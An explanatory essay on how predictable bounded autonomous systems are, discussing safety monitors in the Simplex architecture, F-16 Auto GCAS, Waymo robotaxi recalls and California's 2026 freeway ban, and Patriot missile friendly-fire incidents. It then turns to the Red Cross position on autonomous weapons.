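The standard IEEE 2846-2022 covers what an automated vehicle should assume about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver about to pass a pedestrian. The driver could allow for the pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable. A car that always allowed for the jump would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

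The standard lists the minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider in given scenarios, but doesn't give values for them. It applies to any safety model, not just RSS. A companion recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to choose the values, update them as a scene develops and check them. The IEEE working group says following this practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In 2025 IEEE approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a.

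Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to fix the values. Under the standard, one manufacturer could justify a gap of 24 metres and another 43 metres. A driver who looks in the mirror and sees a self-driving car 35 metres behind can't tell whether it is about to brake or come closer.

### A planner with a monitor

A designer can use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a safety monitor because it does not tell a car where to go. If a planner proposes a lane change that would break a rule, for example, the monitor replaces it with braking or staying in lane. The planner can be as complicated as the designer likes, because the proof covers only the monitor and the response it triggers.

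The general form of this design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first developed to try out new control programs safely on critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divide it into three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but which nobody has shown to be safe
- a safe controller, which does something simple, such as stopping
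- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

In one experiment, a neural network steered a wheeled rover along a laboratory corridor using distances from a laser scanner. A monitor divided the space around the rover into zones. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, a safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second of detecting the box.

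The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop, and the monitor kept it within the speed limits by repeatedly slowing it down. However, the rover weaved from side to side, which made its path harder to predict.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, so large zones at the sides would have stopped the rover unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller, partly because the network normally couldn't request more than 1 m/s. The side limits therefore relied on the controller behaving normally, even though the monitor was there to guard against cases where it didn't, and the simulated attack broke that assumption.

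A monitor can give the planner only as much freedom as engineers can prove safe. It has to step in while the safe controller can still rescue the robot, so engineers need to know the set of situations from which a rescue is certain. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitor will intervene too soon if engineers can prove only part of this set.

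Suppose the hospital's medicine robot moves at 1 m/s and takes a tenth of a second to react. If engineers can prove that its brakes always slow it by at least 2 m/s², the monitor can let it come within 35 centimetres of a trolley before braking. If they can prove only 0.5 m/s², the monitor must brake at 1.1 metres, even if the brakes are much better than that. Better evidence about the brakes would therefore make the robot more capable without any change to its planner. Jäger and colleagues instead have the robot switch between several safe controllers, depending on the circumstances, to widen the range in which the planner may act.

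Other researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary interventions by letting the two sides exchange information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this for object detection, while an earlier design, Neural Simplex, let the safe controller send limited information to the complex one. As the two sides share more, engineers have to check more carefully that a fault in the complex part can't spread to the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned systems because completely verifying a realistic one is not yet feasible.

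### An F-16 that pulls itself up

In the F-16 fighter, the pilot takes the place of the high-performance controller, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when pilots pass out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target.

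The system uses satellite positioning to locate the aircraft and compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it starts a recovery at the last instant. Air Combat Command's design requirements include that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. An earlier recovery would leave more margin for error, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

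Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes an account of one rescue. A student pilot passed 12,320 feet in a dive at 587 knots while his instructor shouted at him to recover. Two seconds later he was at 10,800 feet, diving at 55 degrees. Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, when he was losing roughly 900 feet a second and was less than ten seconds from the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

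The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because its count is later. Before the Air Force fitted the system to about 640 F-16s, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the F-16's remaining life. Both counts of pilots saved already exceed the 10 people forecast.

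The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but it helped to develop the system, and the figure is harder to check than a list of rescued pilots. Auto GCAS protects only against this kind of crash, so engineers have developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions and are combining the two.

### What the limits leave open

An instructor who knows that a student's F-16 has a working Auto GCAS can expect it to pull up before it hits the ground, but can't use this to predict whether the student will turn left, climb or start another dive. Similarly, if a self-driving car that follows RSS is 80 metres behind another car at 20 m/s and needs a 43-metre gap, someone who knows only the five RSS rules can't predict whether it will move closer, keep its distance, drop back or change lane.

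The nurse who steps in front of the medicine robot only needs to know the limit. But a driver waiting to pull out of a side road wants to know whether an approaching car will turn or go straight on, since its limits may allow both. The car would have to signal its choice or move in a way that made it clear.

A designer can make the choice easier to predict by tightening the limits. On the ring, the clockwise law allows each vehicle only one move, so a worker who knows the law can predict that move without knowing anything about the vehicle's planner. The law also makes the planner useless, and the vehicle has to make eleven moves to reach the station directly behind it.

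## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company says it provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Other drivers, cyclists and police officers have never seen the software, so they have to predict what the cars will do from traffic law and experience, and in 2025 and 2026 their predictions were sometimes wrong.

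### Cautious cars become assertive

Waymo's cars first became known for following traffic rules strictly, which sometimes made them block traffic. For example, a car that won't cross a solid line can get stuck behind a double-parked van until the driver returns. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars "confidently assertive". Some road users told the newspaper that they could no longer predict what the cars would do.

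The change probably made the cars harder to predict for some people but not for others. A cyclist who had learned over two years that Waymos always hang back would have had to relearn how they behave. A visitor who knew only how people drive might have found the new cars easier to predict, because they took their turn at a junction when a person would. An assertive car can also edge forward before it goes, which is a simple kind of legible motion. The complaints were impressions, and testing them would take an experiment like Dragan's, with clips from before and after the change.

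In September 2025, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police who were looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* suggests that the more aggressive software may have led to riskier driving, and mentions a car that drove through a police standoff. It gives no evidence that the new software caused this.

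### Pedestrians and a car that always yields

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball had described a reason to make such cars less accommodating. He treated a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually let a human driver go first if they aren't sure the driver will stop. A self-driving car will avoid risks, so pedestrians can step out in front of it with impunity, which will slow the car on busy streets.

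Some made-up payoffs show how this works. Going first is worth 1 point and waiting is worth 0. In a collision, the pedestrian loses 100 points and the car's owner loses 50. In each pair below, the pedestrian's payoff comes first.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −100, −50 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If p is the probability that the car keeps going, crossing is worth (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p, to the pedestrian. Waiting is worth 0 points, so crossing is better only if p is below about 1%. With a human driver who fails to stop 5% of the time, crossing is worth −4.05 points, so the pedestrian waits. With a robotaxi that fails to stop 0.1% of the time, crossing is worth 0.9 points, so one pedestrian after another crosses, and the car gets no points until the crowd thins out.

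Predictability and capability conflict here. The car gets through the crowd only if people doubt that it will stop, and announcing that it always brakes for pedestrians would remove that doubt. But the conflict is limited to whether the car will stop for pedestrians. Waymo could make its cars much easier to predict when they merge, turn or pull over without giving pedestrians any further advantage.

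Millard-Ball thought the pedestrians' advantage was partly good because it could encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking. The game leaves out courtesy, jaywalking laws and the human driver in the next lane, who may not stop. Pedestrians also have to trust that the car's sensors will detect them and that the car will yield.

### When the traffic lights went out

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop at a dark signal and then take turns with other traffic, but many stopped and stayed there. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, explains that the cars stop in any unclear situation. They normally then contact a remote assistant, who can prompt them to move, but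 that day the assistants had more requests than they could handle.

Waymo gave a similar account. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but sometimes requested confirmation first, and that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog.

Requesting help from a remote assistant is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it fails when the same problem makes many cars request help at once. Suppose that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, requests come in at different times and most cars wait only a few seconds for an assistant. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars request help within ten minutes, the assistants will have answered 400 by then. The other 600 cars will still be standing in the road, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

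According to GSMinfo, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation spent several minutes getting past another. The city's emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls.

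Drivers who knew the rule about taking turns at a junction with dark signals could have predicted cars that followed it. The confirmation requests made the cars less predictable to those drivers and less capable. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation. Less human direction probably improves both predictability and capability here, provided that the cars can recognise a dark signal and take their turn.

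### Recalls over buses and water

Waymo owns its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive. Its recalls in this period include the following.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Moved off before a school bus had finished |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow but not stop for a flooded lane |
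| June 2026 | 3,871 | Could enter freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could enter and keep driving in closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could go before an officer directing traffic released them |

Similar failures can need different repairs, depending on their cause. In a failure of perception, the car doesn't detect something or misidentifies it. When a rule is missing, the car identifies the thing correctly, but its program doesn't specify the right response. In a failure of judgement, the program weighs several considerations and gives the wrong one priority.

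US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for such a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. The cars had evidently detected the bus but lacked a reliable rule for when they could go. The filing also mentions features that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. One possible explanation is that these features made cars move out of a bus's way, so that a rule meant to help the bus overrode the one meant to protect the children.

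The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a Waymo car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had suspended operations at the times in question, as requested, and whether it had a software fix.

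On 12 January 2026, after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, one of them passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question the car had sent about the bus. The car should have waited, but its request allowed the assistant to release it. As in the off-switch game, deferring to a person helped only to the extent that the person was reliable.

Waymo could have a second assistant confirm every "No". If each assistant were wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. But they would be looking at the same pictures, so glare that hid a bus's lights would probably mislead both. A stricter rule would let an assistant stop the car but never release it while the car's sensors might be detecting flashing lights. The car would then sometimes wait behind an empty, parked bus, which is a much smaller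 mistake.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the violations had happened after the update. Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fault with flooded roads is closer to poor judgement. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down, but did not always stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo filed the recall after one of its cars slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, but it neither keeps the car out of deep water nor gets the passenger through it.

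### An officer hidden by traffic

Police officers directing traffic by hand override the lights and signs. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo reached a junction where officers were doing this. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of recall filing 26E087, gives the sequence:

1. The car correctly recognised an officer's order to stop, and stopped before the line.
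2. Cross traffic hid the officer from the car's sensors.
3. The traffic cleared, and the car moved off although the officer had not signalled it to go.
4. It collided with another vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what is probably Waymo's report of the same collision. It describes a crash in Austin that month at 8 miles per hour, with property damage but no reported injuries. Waymo told regulators that it knew of no other collision with this cause.

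The car's program did not keep the officer's order in force while a lorry hid the officer. Better cameras would not have solved this, because they can't see through a lorry. In the terms used earlier for the car-park gate, the program needed a "held by an officer" state and an entry specifying that the car stays held if the officer disappears from view.

The car also needs a way to leave that state if the officer walks away without waving it on. A timer would be easy to check, but its length would be hard to choose. A five-second timer would cause the same collision if a lorry blocked the view for ten seconds, and a five-minute timer would leave the car blocking an empty junction. The car could also look for evidence that the officer has gone, such as other drivers following the lights again, or ask a remote assistant. An officer who knew only that "the car obeys hand signals" would not know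 which of these to expect.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. It filed the recall on 19 November.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to the company's chronology, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade says his taxi sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it.

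NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a failure of perception and the second is poor judgement. A car in a queue of merging traffic may rate the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place because there is nothing in it to hit. It could drive down that lane while keeping every distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires.

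Waymo paused freeway trips in May. In mid-June the company began updating its software so that cars would avoid closed construction zones and detect if they were in one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall data. Freeway trips resumed in the summer. Cars then entered closed lanes again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to filing 26E086, as summarised by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of these entries caused a collision or an injury.

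Waymo's cars were making half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in those 40 days, so the eleven entries come to roughly one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, because many trips used only ordinary streets. A passenger could still reasonably have ignored the risk, but it would have been much harder to ignore for someone laying cones every night on a freeway that hundreds of Waymos use.

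On 6 November Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain to keep them away from closed lanes. After three more entries on 9 November, Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days. Tiền Phong reports that the whole fleet had this temporary fix by 11 November. A limit on where a car may drive is a simple and reliable rule, but to apply one to closed lanes, Waymo has to know where the closures are. Crews can move their cones at any time, so a list of closures goes out of date much faster than a map of a hospital.

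### The traffic break and the ban

On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco also met a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. This one was held so that someone could clear debris from the road. Freedom Bunker describes a video in which the Waymo speeds past stopped traffic and tries to get round the patrol cars, at one point with its indicator on. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the hard shoulder.

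The published accounts don't explain why. The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police. It may have recognised them but had no rule that treats a slow police car as an order to stay behind it, or it may have had such a rule but ranked it below getting past an obstruction. Most drivers understand a traffic break the first time they see one, from the flashing lights and the slowing traffic. The car's indicator did show the officers which way it was about to go.

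On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the traffic break and an incident near Burlingame, in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101. It noted that these incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

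The order has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed the two recalls covering 4,488 cars, which Rivers takes to be the entire fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

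The ban protects construction workers without improving the software. While it lasts, they can predict that no driverless Waymo will come through the cones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that passengers may face different routes, longer rides and higher fares as a result.

### What the crash record measures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than cars with human drivers. These figures cover what the company calls rider-only miles, driven with no human at the wheel. TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* gives the total as 271.3 million miles.

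A robotaxi that works mainly on city streets will have different crashes from a commuter who spends an hour a day on a freeway, so researchers try to compare robotaxis with human crash rates from the same places and kinds of road. They also have to count crashes the same way for both. Robotaxi companies must report many minor collisions to the federal government, but two human drivers who scrape bumpers may never tell anyone. One way to correct for this is to read each robotaxi report and count only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

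Insurance claims avoid part of this difficulty. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which is 88% and 92% fewer than the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which someone blames the insured driver, so the method largely leaves out cases in which another car ran into a Waymo. With so few injury claims, two more would have reduced the difference from 92% to 85%. Waymo's involvement is another reason for caution, though Swiss Re has a commercial interest in estimating such risks accurately.

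*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. It also reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the distance driven there must have more than tripled. Passengers choosing a taxi should care about the rate, but hospitals and fire stations have to plan for the total number of accidents.

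Waymo's record is still too short to draw strong conclusions about deaths. Human drivers in the US average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Most of Waymo's safe miles were on ordinary streets, so they are weak evidence about safety on freeways.

Crash rates don't include the eleven entries into closed lanes, which caused no collisions, or the ambulance's 40-minute delay. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo. William White, an Austin police officer, said that Waymos don't always cause problems, but that the problems they do cause are much harder to deal with than a human driver's. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

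A passenger can therefore be fairly confident of arriving unhurt, but crash statistics averaged over 271 million miles are little help to a police officer standing in a junction who needs to know what a particular car will do in the next five seconds.

### Notices, deadlines and restrictions

The officers in San Bruno couldn't ticket the car that made the U-turn because California law let them ticket only a human driver. Arizona and Texas had already changed their laws to let police cite a car's registered owner. California's Assembly Bill 1777 is milder, and since 1 July 2026 it has let police issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the company when its car breaks a traffic law. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains that repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly strong measures, up to the loss of the company's licence to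 operate.

The Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, objected that human drivers get an expensive ticket, not a "courtesy note", for the same mistake. The threat to its permit matters far more to Waymo, though, than a fine of a few hundred dollars would. The regulator also learns from the notices about offences that cause no crash. Although a single notice may describe a freak event, twenty about the same kind of junction point to a fault that an engineer can look for.

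The California DMV announced broader rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can send an electronic order for a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A quick answer would have helped dispatchers during the San Francisco power cut, but an order to leave would have been less useful for cars already waiting for an assistant's permission to move.

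The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations without suspending all of them. This suits a robot that performs well in most of its operating domain but badly in one part. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates robotaxi fares, explains in a letter about Waymo's service that the state already has to approve any expansion of the area where a company's driverless cars carry the public. The freeway order instead takes away roads that the state had previously allowed.

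### Testing what a car can do

Notices and recalls come after a car has done something wrong. Federal regulators also plan to test *behavioral competencies*, the things a car must be able to do in the traffic it will regularly meet, such as keeping to its lane or responding to a hazard. NHTSA's 2016 guidance already used the term and included a list of 28 competencies that researchers in California had drawn up, among them responding to work zones and following a police officer who is directing traffic. Ten years later, Waymo's two November recalls concerned these same skills.

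A competency test lets road users rely on certain behaviour without reading any software. If every approved car has to stop for an officer's raised hand, an officer can predict that a car of any make will stop. But the result depends heavily on how the examiners set up the test. The car in the May collision would have passed a simple test, since it recognised the signal and stopped. To find the fault, an examiner would have had to drive a lorry between the car and the officer, then wait to see whether the car moved.

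Examiners could also run the test at night, in rain, with two officers, or with green traffic lights. With the lorry, these five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations, which is manageable on a test track or in a simulator. Examiners would still have to think of including the lorry, and they would have to keep some combinations secret, or manufacturers could tune their cars to the published ones.

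Some situations have no single correct action for a test to require. TechRadar describes a video of an empty Waymo that got stuck on an active railway crossing in San Diego and reversed through the barrier to avoid a train. Many commenters approved of the move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records the earlier recall of 1,212 Waymos, whose software could let them run into gates and chains. A test based on that recall might well fail a car for hitting a barrier, but a car that always passed that test would have stayed in front of the train in San Diego.

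## Autonomous weapons and the demand for predictability

A police officer facing a robotaxi needs to know what it will do in the next few seconds. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must predict its behavior further ahead, because she has to judge whether an attack will be lawful before launching it. The law of war requires her to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. She can't weigh the harm against the military gain without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

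The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a *target profile*, a general description of what to attack. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that an autonomous weapon need not use AI and that a remote-controlled drone may not be autonomous.

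Suppose the commander sends out a drone to destroy any military radar truck it detects in a valley over the next six hours. Because she knows its rule, she can foresee that it will dive at a radar truck, but not that the truck's crew will park beside a clinic. The hospital porter likewise couldn't foresee where someone would leave a trolley.

### How Patriot classified its targets

The US Army's Patriot system, which consists of radars, control stations and missile launchers, shows how a weapon with explicit rules can surprise its operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar signals.

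Patriot's software classified each object partly by how it flew. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements. The system also sent a coded radio query, called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The software treated the lack of an answer as a sign that the object was hostile.

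*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of operating the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, it fired only if an operator authorised the launch, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's internal study of its operators after 2003.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, among friendly aircraft, and early studies found its rules unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army judged this a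 success and came to rely on automatic mode.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no answer to their IFF query, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

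IFF could have saved the Tornado in two ways. The aircraft should have answered an encrypted query, but its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry called this isolation "autonomous" operation, which is unrelated to automatic mode.

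After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the launchers on standby, which let the rest of the system stay in automatic mode without firing. This gave the system four possible combinations:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Doesn't fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Doesn't fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

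On 2 April, radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and in semi-automatic mode the order would have done only that. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

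A fault produced the false missile, but the launch followed from the rules. The standby setting, which commanders had introduced to give people more control, had turned a routine order into an order to fire. Anyone who remembered the table and knew the mode could have predicted the launch, but the officer either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

### What the inquiries blamed

US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. The Ministry of Defence also blamed the broad criteria, the rules for firing in self-defence, the crew's training, the missing codes, the battery's isolation, the planning of flight routes and misleading instructions to aircrew.

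The inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown placed more blame on the soldiers. It found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary gave no details. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since the board already knew the outcome and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

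The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three general failings. The IFF system worked very poorly, and Patriot units had too little information about what else was in the air. Their "largely automatic" way of operating was also better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

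A rule that is rarely wrong can still be dangerous. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Yet only one sortie in about 20,500 ended that way. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of its engagements would have hit friendly aircraft, because under the same rules an alarm would have been much more likely to come from a real missile.

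Some people could have foreseen this kind of accident. Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this knowledge didn't reach the crews' training, which taught them to trust the system without question. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. This account is his own and reflects well on him, but he claims only that specialists can predict what kinds of error such a system will lead to, not when or how often.

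After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That made them much easier for pilots to predict. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The Board's longer-term answer was to give operators more control. The Army changed the chain of command and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. A general at the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Friendly fire has also continued with other weapons. New Lines Magazine reports that a US Navy ship shot down a US jet over the Red Sea in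 December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability from understandability, the extent to which people can make sense of how and why a system does what it does.

Patriot's classification of the Tornado was easy to understand afterwards, because investigators could see that the aircraft's descent fitted the criteria. The crew hadn't predicted it because they didn't know how broad the criteria were. A learned image-recognition program may be predictable even though nobody can say which features of a picture it relies on. If it identifies tanks correctly in 97% of tests, a commander can predict how often it will be right in similar conditions.

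Investigators need to understand a weapon after an attack, but a commander also needs some understanding of it beforehand, to know when a prediction no longer holds. If the program has learned to recognise the snow behind the tanks in its training pictures instead of the tanks, its 97% score is no guide to how well it will work in a desert.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt a treaty with two prohibitions. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently understand, predict and explain", to turn its wording into the active voice. The second would ban those designed or used to attack people, mainly on ethical grounds. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted states to limit:

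- the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature
- how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- the situations in which anyone uses it, for example to places without civilians.

It also wanted people to supervise the weapons effectively, with the ability to step in and switch them off in time.

These limits amount to bounded autonomy. The drone's user still wouldn't know which truck it would hit, but she could examine the area beforehand and judge whether any strike there would be acceptable.

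Some limits reduce the drone's capability more than others. Suppose that in each square kilometre of the valley, a civilian vehicle that the drone would mistake for a radar truck appears once every 50 hours on average, and a real radar truck once every 20 hours. If the vehicles appear independently, the chance that the drone meets at least one of a given kind is 1 − exp(−n), where n is the average number of that kind it would meet.

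| Limits on the drone | Chance of meeting a civilian vehicle | Chance of meeting a radar truck |
|---|---|---|
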